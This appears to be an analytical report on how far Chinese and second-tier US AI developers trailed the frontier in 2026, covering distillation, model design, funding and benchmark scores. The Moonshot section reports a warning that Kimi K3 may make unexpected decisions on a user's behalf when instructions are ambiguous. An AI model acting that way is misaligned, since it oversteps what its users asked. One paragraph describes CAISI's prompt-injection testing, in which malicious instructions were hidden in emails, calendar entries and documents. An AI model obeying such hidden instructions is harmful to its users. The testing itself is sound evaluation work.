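| 3 | 5.3 |
| 6 (upper bound from Olmo 3) | 8.7 |

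The estimate of two to five months assumes that distillation is worth between 1.5 and three times a follower's compute. The higher figure fits Epoch AI's guess of several times, and the lower is closer to the sceptics' view. On this estimate, Washington could be right that distillation is Chinese developers' largest single advantage, but they would still be less than a year behind without it. Lambert and Brand think distillation can gain a developer a few months in a specific field.

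The narrow gap between Kimi K3 and the American leaders doesn't show whether distillation alone could explain Kimi K3's performance. Chan (2026) argues in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that the gap is too narrow for that, but very effective distillation would also produce a narrow gap. A student model doesn't always have to remain weaker than its teacher. Lambert believes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus so effectively.

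### Telling copying from independent skill

A model that calls itself Claude has almost certainly trained on some of Claude's text, but this doesn't show how much of its ability came from that text. Its pattern of strengths and weaknesses could be more informative. The Decoder, for example, attributes Kimi K3's poor cyber scores to Anthropic blocking the answers a model would need to learn those skills from Claude.

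That explanation fits Kimi K3 but not the other accused developers. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber skills than in overall ability, even though the US agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling both Claude and GPT. Kimi K3's weakness could equally come from less reinforcement learning on long tasks.

A better experiment would train one of two copies of the same base model on a rival's answers, then give both copies the same reinforcement learning. The difference between their scores on unpublished tests would measure what distillation contributed. Lambert and Brand doubt that a Chinese developer will ever publish such a comparison, since it would reveal how the company got around its rivals' protections. Academic researchers could run a smaller version with an open-weight teacher model.

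A long interruption of access would also test Washington's view. If Chinese progress slowed some months after American laboratories blocked distillation, and slowed most at the companies that had relied on it, that would support the view. The 19 days without Fable 5 were too short for such a test, and older Claude models were still available.

### If the best models stay private

Leading laboratories could force such a test by withholding their strongest models. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, expects that the abilities of companies that depend on distillation won't last as defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback, which would hurt independent companies more than large ones with plenty of their own data,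 such as ByteDance.

The formula supports parts of both views. Losing distillation would cause a one-time drop in the effectiveness of a follower's compute, so its lag would grow by a few months and then stay at that level unless the follower found a substitute. One possible substitute is purchased data. A researcher in Beijing told Shao that Chinese developers wait two or three months for an American buyer's exclusive rights to a dataset to expire, then pay a tenth or a twentieth of the original price.

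The laboratories need customers, and Interconnects doubts that any of them will soon stop selling access to outside developers. The US agencies instead recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would unknowingly get worse answers.

Longer delays before release are more plausible, and they would make the lag harder to measure. Suppose a follower normally matches a leading model six months after a laboratory finishes and releases it. The laboratory then starts keeping each model private for four months. The follower cannot train on the model's outputs during that time but continues its own research, so it matches the model eight months after completion instead of six. The follower is now further behind, but published estimates count from the release date, so they would show the lag falling from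 six months to four.

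## Chinese developers

Between January 2025 and July 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai repeatedly overtook one another for the best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek was funded by a hedge fund, Alibaba funds its models from its shopping and cloud business, Moonshot has private investors, and Z.ai is a university spin-off that trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They publish many of their methods and borrow from each other. China's progress is hard to interrupt because it has several strong companies, although a single company with all their chips might progress faster. Most of them release their models' weights, but in 2026 some delayed the weights, attached conditions to them or kept their best models closed.

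### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. It took no outside money for its first three years, and Liang's quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for the company's research and chips, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026).

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came out in January 2025, five weeks after the first frontier model of the same ability. Nvidia then suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recall in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). R1 showed that a small company could reproduce a new kind of model within months of first seeing one. DeepSeek's lead within China did not last, and as of September 2026 its most recent model to set a clear Chinese record on Epoch's index was the updated R1 of May 2025.

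V4 followed in April 2026, 15 months after R1. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimates that the larger version, V4 Pro, trails the frontier in reasoning by about three to six months. CAISI had interpreted the report's benchmark scores as showing that V4 matched American models that were two months old. CAISI's own estimate of the lag is eight months, which is two to five months longer than DeepSeek's estimate. That difference is smaller than the six months implied by CAISI's reading of the scores. In DeepSeek's internal tests on agent tasks, V4 Pro performed close to Claude Opus 4.5, which is consistent with the five-month lag that AISI found on short cyber tasks.

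By then DeepSeek was losing staff. Huxiu notes that ten of the nearly 300 people who worked on V4 had left by the time the report appeared. Guo Daya, a core researcher on R1, reportedly joined ByteDance, and Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first large model, went to Tencent. DeepSeek had given its employees share options, but these had no market price because the company had no outside investors, and larger companies were offering cash.

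Liang therefore opened the company to investors. The first round, in June, raised about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang himself. It also valued a new pool of staff options at roughly 17.5 billion yuan. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors the goal was still artificial general intelligence. A second round of about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) reportedly closed in October. Liang still owns more than 75% of the company.

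DeepSeek's sales are small by comparison. Its revenue from January to July was 475 million yuan, or about $70 million, and it lost 715 million yuan. The revenue figure is hard to reconcile with outside estimates of $0.5 billion to $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. For even the lower estimate to be right, almost 60% of the seven months' revenue would have to have come in July. Sales may have grown very quickly after V4, and DeepSeek raised its prices in August, but the estimates could also be too high.

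Much of the new money is for computing power. DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, but Huawei can initially supply only about 16,000. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes plans to use these chips as the main training hardware for its next flagship model, V5. If V5 is late, a chip shortage could easily be the reason, rather than a lack of research ideas.

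### Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin, a machine-learning researcher, founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023, and Alibaba has been a major investor since 2024. Moonshot has pursued larger models more consistently than the other three. Kimi K2, from July 2025, had one trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion a year later. Moonshot says in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that it had the largest open model for nine of the preceding 12 months.

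K3 came closer to the frontier on Epoch's index than any Chinese model since Alibaba's Qwen3 a year earlier. On Arena's general text ranking, it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot AI itself conceded that K3 trailed Sol and Claude Fable 5 overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience", and warned that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous.

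According to Moonshot's launch post, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips. Moonshot also had to recalibrate one benchmark for Nvidia's H20, the weaker chip designed for China, and ran another on H20s although the official version uses H100s.

Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens of new input for K3, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. The long agent job described earlier, which cost $1.85 with V4 Pro at its May prices, would cost $10.35 with K3. Customers wanted K3 despite the price. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days because it had run out of computing capacity.

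Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, three months after K3. The new model is better than K3 but has the same number of parameters. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning in areas such as coding, financial research and long agent tasks.

### Z.ai

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. It released its first GLM model in March 2021, 20 months before ChatGPT. On 8 January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. Its market value rose from $7 billion at the listing to $65 billion by mid-July, although its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI.

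Z.ai has released new versions more often than DeepSeek. GLM-5 came out in February 2026, GLM-5.1 in April, GLM-5.2 in June, GLM-5.3 in August and GLM-5.4 in November. Frequent small releases give customers improvements sooner, but make any single release a poor measure of the company's progress.

GLM-5.2 attracted the most attention abroad. A former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind called it the first open model good enough for daily use, and it was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*. The timing probably helped, because Z.ai made the model available on 13 June, a day after Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5.

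CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 resists some hijacking attacks, a strength that capability scores don't measure. It tried 31 publicly known attacks that hide malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none made the model carry out the attacker's task. Attacks that CAISI tailored to each model did work on GLM-5.2, but they took more attempts than on other open-weight models and fewer than on American closed models.

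Z.ai's GLM-5.4 added the ability to understand images, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026). Moonshot's K3 already had it in July, so Z.ai was behind a domestic rival on this feature even as it competed with American companies in coding.

### Alibaba

Alibaba can pay for its Qwen models from its shopping and cloud businesses. It maintains models of many sizes and types, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each concentrate on one flagship, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Many Chinese developers started by building on Meta's open-weight Llama, but in September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face.

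Alibaba makes small models but has also competed at the top. It set three of the nine clear Chinese records on Epoch's index between January 2025 and July 2026, as many as Moonshot.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 and claimed that it scored near the top of coding benchmarks and beat both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 a week earlier, so Alibaba was comparing its model with the previous version. Coding is also where Chinese models have tended to look strongest on public tests.

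The efficiency gains may matter more to customers. Xinhua reports that, at a high reasoning setting, Qwen4-Max uses 35% fewer tokens than its predecessor and costs about 60% less per task. The reduction in tokens would cut the cost by only 35%, so the average cost per token must also have fallen by nearly 40%.

### How the models save computing power

An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In each layer of V4 Pro, the router picks six of 384 experts, and another expert is always active.

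Each expert in the model has about 66 million parameters, based on the dimensions in *DeepSeek-V4*. The experts across all 61 layers total about 1.55 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model, but only 28 billion of these are used for each token. Attention and other shared parts bring the total used per token to 49 billion.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
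| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

The rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per parameter per token, counts only active parameters. By that rule, training V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens took DeepSeek about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations before reinforcement learning. That is less than half the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released three years earlier. A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would have needed 33 times as many operations for the same number of tokens. The true saving in compute is smaller, because a dense model could reach the same ability with fewer parameters.

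The method saves arithmetic but not memory, since a computer must hold every expert in case the router picks it. It also makes training less stable. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's errors to the expert layers. To counter them, it chose each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the router. This slows training by about 20%, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump.

The second major saving is in attention, the part of a model that uses information from earlier text. The model stores a set of numbers for each token, and ordinary attention compares each new token with the stored numbers for every earlier one. With a million earlier tokens, each new token requires a million comparisons in every layer.

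V4 Pro alternates between two kinds of compressed attention. With a context of one million tokens, the first merges the numbers for every four tokens into a single entry, leaving 250,000 entries, and then picks the 1,024 most relevant with a search that takes little compute. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry, leaving about 7,800, and uses them all. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed to preserve the detail of recent text.

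With a million tokens of preceding text, V4 Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory to store that text, although it has a third more active parameters. The savings are much smaller for short texts, so they matter most for agents and for reinforcement learning on long tasks. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention also reduces the memory and computation needed for long inputs, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains.

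A third saving comes from Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights after each batch of training text. It spreads each adjustment more evenly across a layer's weights, which helps the model learn more from the same text. Moonshot added a safeguard against attention scores growing too large and trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in errors, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Such jumps can force a developer to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat days of training.

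These figures can't establish that Chinese developers have become more efficient than American ones, because each company compares its new model with its own older one. Moonshot says K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much from each unit of compute as K2's did. But K2 was a year older, and training methods across the field had earlier improved by a factor of at least 2.5 a year, so Moonshot may only have kept pace. It also used more compute per token, since K3.1 Pro has over three times as many active parameters as K2.

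The histories of Chinese developers don't show that export controls made them use chips more efficiently. Meinhardt and colleagues plausibly link the popularity of mixture-of-experts models in China to the shortage of chips. But Mistral in France used the design before DeepSeek's V3, and there is no Chinese developer with plentiful chips to compare with the others.

The choice of cases also favours successful companies. The same paper lists six Chinese start-ups known as the AI "tigers": Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. Only Z.ai and Moonshot have set a clear national record on Epoch's index since R1. A history of those two alone would make catching up look easier than it was for the typical start-up.

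### The wider field

More than a dozen Chinese organisations have released powerful models openly, and several others sell closed ones. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has the most popular Chinese chatbot, Doubao. Its Seedance is among the strongest video generators, a strength that an index of language models doesn't measure. Gul recounts that a realistic Seedance clip of two film stars fighting alarmed Hollywood in 2026, and that ByteDance paused Seedance's international launch after studios threatened to sue.

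Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, launched Hy4 in early November, a model that can understand images and operate a computer. Tencent is also one of DeepSeek's two largest outside investors, so it also profits if DeepSeek succeeds. MiniMax, one of the tigers, released the open-weight M3 in June and earns nearly as much as Moonshot.

Some of the newer competitors come from unrelated businesses. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all building language models from scratch. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household appliances, released its first MiMo model in 2025, and within 12 months its models handled nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic. Luo Fuli, who leads MiMo, came from DeepSeek.

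The food-delivery company Meituan already had a LongCat model among the highest-rated open-weight models on Arena in December 2025, in a ranking that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce. Gul says that Meituan entered the field with LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, but the company had at least six months of experience by then, so LongCat 2.0 was a less sudden success than it seemed.

### Whether many competitors are harder to outrun

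Gul argues that many developers are harder to beat than one leading developer, because others remain if one fails and any of them could make an unexpected advance.

Epoch's scores suggest that if Moonshot, China's best developer that summer, had never finished Kimi K3, the country would have been set back by a few weeks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came out in August with a lower score, but it was only 4.9 months behind the frontier, compared with 4.4 months for K3.

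Competition can slow Chinese developers down, because they divide a limited supply of chips. Each uses its share to run its own experiments, train its own models and serve its own customers. If four companies of equal size pooled their chips, they would have four times the computing power that each has alone. According to the earlier formula relating computing power to the lag, this would shorten the lag by 6.7 months.

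The advantage of having four separate attempts seems smaller. Of the models released in the summer of 2026, K3 was 4.4 months behind the leading laboratories when it came out, Qwen 3.8 Max 4.9 months, DeepSeek's V4 Pro update 6.2 months and GLM-5.2 6.9 months. K3 was only 1.2 months ahead of the average of the four.

In practice, a merger would gain much less than 6.7 months. A large stock of chips doesn't guarantee a strong model, as Meta and xAI have found. The Chinese companies already avoid some duplicated work by publishing what they learn. K3 uses a version of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, and V4 uses Muon, which Moonshot had already shown to work at large scale. Staff who change employers also spread knowledge, although DeepSeek has lost some of its best researchers this way.

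The evidence suggests that having many competing developers protects China's AI progress from a bad year at any one company, but it probably doesn't advance the best Chinese models faster than a single well-run national champion would.

The division of chips could become a greater disadvantage as models grow. An industry analyst cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) expects most leading Chinese models to have five to eight trillion parameters by 2027. If the number of active parameters rises in proportion, fewer companies will be able to build a flagship model.

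### Why most of them release weights

The shortage of chips is one reason to publish a model's weights. Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted K3, but once it published the weights, other companies could run the model on their own machines. Krywko describes this as turning other companies' computing power into a competitive advantage. Z.ai has used the same approach. The acknowledgements in *GLM-5* (2026) list 21 companies and services that host the model, including Amazon's and Google's clouds.

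K3's open weights are mostly useful to hosts with large clusters of chips. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked chips.

Open weights also help little-known companies gain a reputation. Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers at these companies see open releases as a way to earn credibility abroad and benefit from outside improvements. Foreign customers can run an open model without sending any data to China. The Chinese government has also encouraged open releases, and competition pushes other developers to follow. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

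A developer that trails the leading laboratories also gives up little revenue by publishing its model's weights, because few customers will pay a premium for a closed model that is half a year behind. This reason to publish weakens as the model approaches the frontier.

### Signs of change

Licences became looser and then tighter again. In 2024, Alibaba restricted some Qwen2.5 models to research, and DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of V3. In 2025, both released newer models under standard licences that allow almost any use. Moonshot then included special terms for large resellers in K3's licence. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) interprets these terms as a move towards sustainable revenue.

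Developers also sell their models for a while before publishing the weights. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports a wait of three days for GLM-5.2 and 11 days for K3, whose weights came out on 27 July. Z.ai also delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, and K3.1 Pro launched in October but its weights did not appear until November.

Delaying the release of a model's weights makes commercial sense. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash immediately and quickly lost OpenRouter customers to other hosts. If it had waited even a month, it would have kept most of them through the period when a new model attracts the most interest.

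Alibaba went further and kept Qwen4-Max closed, promising only smaller versions to the public. It had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. If Moonshot and Z.ai also kept their best models closed, the best open-weight model would fall behind the best Chinese one. Estimates of the open-weight lag would then rise even if Chinese developers were catching up.

The Chinese government may also limit what companies can release. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

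Under these rules, a developer could sell a restricted model to foreigners as a service without a licence but would presumably need one to publish its weights. That would give companies another reason to keep their strongest models closed. The effect depends on which models the final list covers and how readily the ministry grants licences. The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, less than three weeks after it appeared.

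## Second-tier developers in the United States

Chinese developers are short of chips and have less money than the leading laboratories. xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have plenty of both, so they are a good test of whether chips and money are enough to reach the frontier. In 2026, chips and money were enough to bring xAI and Meta within a few months of the frontier. xAI came within two points of the lead on the Artificial Analysis index in August, and Meta came within five in September, but neither took first place and both were further behind by late October. China's Moonshot did about as well, almost certainly with far fewer chips.

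### Grok 4, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. Grok 4 still scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5 on the ECI. Kimi K2 Thinking came within 2.4 points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence in the compute figure | ECI (90% interval) |
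|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 138.7 (135.4–140.1) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (update) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 136.5 (132.4–138.3) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 (145.1–149.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 (fixed by definition) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 (142.8–147.0) |

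The compute estimate for Grok 4 is probably too high, or the one for GPT-5 too low. The frontier rises by about 14 ECI points a year. If that comes from effective compute growing 12-fold a year, as the earlier formula assumes, Grok 4's 7.6 times as much compute should have put it about 11 points above GPT-5, at about 161. If both estimates were right, Grok 4's actual score would mean that xAI got only a twelfth as much from each operation as OpenAI did. Two rich companies training models in the same year probably didn't differ that much.

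The comparison with Kimi K2 Thinking is more reliable, because the two compute estimates would have to be wrong by a combined factor of about 120 for the models to have used equal amounts. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months later, and better methods explain a factor of about 1.4 of the difference. Its lower score explains another factor of 1.5, and distillation perhaps three. Errors in the estimates and waste at xAI would have to explain the remaining factor of about 18.

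Grok 3 is further evidence of waste, and its compute figure is less speculative. It used about 100 times as much compute as the updated DeepSeek-V3 and scored two points higher, though their intervals overlap. Neither is a reasoning model. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, also thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

One possible cause is how xAI divided its chips. In December 2025 it used about a third as much total computing power as OpenAI. If its final training runs were larger than OpenAI's, it must have had much less left for experiments to find out which methods work.

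### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year DeepSeek and Moonshot began. Two years later, its Grok 4 was briefly the best public model on some measures. It topped the Artificial Analysis index at its launch, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, and held METR's record for task length until GPT-5 came out.

Musk merged xAI with his social network, X, in 2025, and SpaceX absorbed the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX gained several AI data centres along with the Grok models (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). By then xAI had fallen well behind. Grok 4.3, released in April 2026, scores 38 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use that August. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released almost two months before Grok 4.3, scored 51 on a nearly identical version in July.

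The recovery was fast. Grok 4.5 scored 54 in July, and Grok 4.6 scored 61 on 12 August, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The first model to score at least 61, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June, so Grok 4.6's backward-looking lag was about two months.

Better data probably contributed. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer supplementary training run on selected model-generated text and engineering data. The company then had Grok 4.5 rewrite the examples for fine-tuning, filtered out faulty ones, and trained the new model on a wide range of agent tasks with reinforcement learning. SpaceX had also agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) congratulated xAI and Cursor on the release of Grok 4.5,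 whose strongest results were in coding and office work by agents.

Grok 4.6 did about as well as the best models on an older version of Terminal-Bench, which tests software work through a command line, but fell behind GPT-5.6 Sol on harder versions. It scored 88.4% on version 2.1. On version 3.0 it scored 26%, against 34.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on version 4.0 it scored 20.3%, against 37.3%. The two models may have seemed equal on version 2.1 mainly because both scored close to the maximum.

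Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September, with a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run weighted towards tasks that take many hours. The results below come from SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026).

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (multi-hour terminal work) | 38.0% | 57.9% |
| CursorBench 4.0 (software engineering) | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 71.0% | 70.0% |
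| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 56.7% | 62.1% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 56.4% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 6.7% |

Grok 4.7 is also cheaper, at $6 per million output tokens compared with $50. But the company's comparison leaves out GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Deutscher reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than Grok 4.7 on EEBench. Cursor, which SpaceX now owns, developed CursorBench.

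Musk's forecasts of xAI's progress have been unreliable. In August he predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". A month later, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), he rated it roughly level with Claude Opus 5 and said Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable. He had also said that Grok 4.8, which has 2.5 trillion parameters, would finish training that week.

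Eight weeks later, on 10 November, Musk announced that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that development was slow partly because xAI decided to replace two software packages with its own C and C++ code. The same day, Musk said that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5 and that Grok 5 would pass that model within two or three months (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). The admission is more credible than the forecast because Musk had a commercial reason not to make it.

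Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 6 December and had no published benchmark results (Schock, *Grok 4.8*, 2026). Even if Grok 5 arrives on time and passes Opus 5.5, it may not reach the frontier, because Claude Fable 5.2 was already six points ahead of Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index in November.

### Meta

Meta led the open-weight field in 2024. Its Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch's index and ranked fifth on Arena that July, according to MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026). The same month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward".

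Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Mark Zuckerberg then overhauled the company's AI work. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data supplier Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The rebuilding was slow, and in February 2026 Meta's best score on Epoch's index was about 19 months behind the frontier's trend line.

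The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July and scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, eight points more than the original (Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026)). GPT-5.4 had reached that level four months earlier. Most of the gain came in scientific reasoning, coding and knowledge. Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed the leading models on agentic office work.

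By September, Muse Spark 1.3 was five points behind the leaders and one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to an Artificial Analysis announcement reproduced by The Code. In October another Meta model, Muse Wonder Full, had the highest score on GDP.pdf, one of the index's nine tests. An earlier version of Muse Spark scored zero on CyScenarioBench, which suggests that Meta is less competitive in cyber skills. A Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind.

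### Where xAI and Meta stand on one index

The table gives the best scores on the Artificial Analysis index. The upper limits come from published rankings. In September none of the six highest-scoring models came from xAI, and the sixth scored 47, so xAI's best score was at most 47. Artificial Analysis reports that on 27 October no model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI scored more than 50.

| 2026 | Leader | xAI | Meta |
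|---|---|---|---|
| July | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 54 (Grok 4.5) | 51 (Muse Spark 1.1) |
| August | 63 (Claude Opus 5) | 61 (Grok 4.6) | – |
| September | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra) | 47 or less | 48 (Muse Spark 1.3) |
| 27 October | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 50 or less | 50 or less |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the tests changed. Raschka (2026), a gallery of model designs that records the index, keeps scores from different versions separate for this reason. Small differences within a row also mean little. Artificial Analysis (2026) acknowledged that changes to the grading and to one test raised Muse Spark 1.2's score by 2.7 points in August.

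xAI's gap grew from two points in August to at least six in September, partly because of the new tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had tied with Grok 4.6, went from two points behind Claude Opus 5 to four points behind it, although neither model had changed. The other two points came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Thinking Machines

In mid-July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six developers with a model above 50 points. Judging by its scores, they were Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai. GPT-5.4 had passed 50 in March, so Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Thinking Machines were more than four months behind. A low position in one month is weak evidence about later months. Google was also missing from the six, but its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, a day after the last ranking in the table above.

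Microsoft's first large in-house model, MAI-1-preview, entered Arena's text ranking in 13th place in August 2025. Amazon, which also sells Anthropic's models, has sold its own Nova models since December 2024.

Nvidia and Thinking Machines publish their models' weights, which gives a tighter limit on their scores. The best score for any downloadable model in October was 32, so Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June, and Thinking Machines' Inkling, from July, can't have scored higher than that. Both were at least 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36.

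Inkling has 975 billion parameters, can process text and images, and has a licence that allows almost any use, according to Tunguz. Thinking Machines released a smaller successor, Inkling 2 Mini, in November. It runs text through the same layers repeatedly to get more out of fewer parameters. It scored only 20 points, but no model with so few active parameters scored higher.

### Which explanations fit

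In December 2025, xAI was using 36% as much computing power as OpenAI, and Meta 57%. According to the earlier formula, if both were as efficient as OpenAI, xAI would be five months behind and Meta just under three. In the summer of 2026, xAI's Grok 4.6 was about two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 about four. Lags on that index tend to be short, so the match is rough, but both are unsurprising given the companies' computing power. Meta's 19-month lag in February is much harder to explain by computing power.

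A late start fits Thinking Machines best as an explanation for trailing the leading laboratories, because the company is the youngest of the six. It doesn't fit xAI well, since Grok 4 set records two years after the company's founding. It doesn't explain Meta's lag, because Meta was working on AI long before OpenAI existed.

Changes of staff and management fit Meta's case better than chip supply does. Meta had plenty of chips throughout, and its results improved only after Zuckerberg put new people in charge. The change also took time, as about ten months passed between the Scale AI investment and the first Muse Spark. However, hiring from a leading laboratory does not guarantee success. Mira Murati came from OpenAI, and her company, Thinking Machines, is still far behind.

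Data is the most plausible explanation for xAI's recovery, given the timing of Cursor's involvement and the size of the gains in coding. But xAI also changed its training methods and lengthened its runs, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects.

Strategy seems to matter most for Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 H100 chips, roughly 2% of the computing power xAI was using a few months later. All three companies profit when OpenAI or Anthropic does well, through investments, cloud sales or chip sales, so they have less reason to spend tens of billions of dollars competing with those labs. The three companies' scores are therefore poor evidence of what a company with their resources could achieve. Meta's reversals on open weights are a weaker explanation for its lag, since publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model less capable.

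## Developers in Europe, Canada, the Gulf and the rest of Asia

Outside the United States and China, the strongest models in the second half of 2026 came from South Korea and France. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best models from both countries were roughly five to seven months behind the frontier, while the best Chinese models had come within one to four months of it. France's best model also trails Chinese models that anyone can download. A country currently gets a more capable model by adapting a Chinese one than by training its own.

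### Lags on one index

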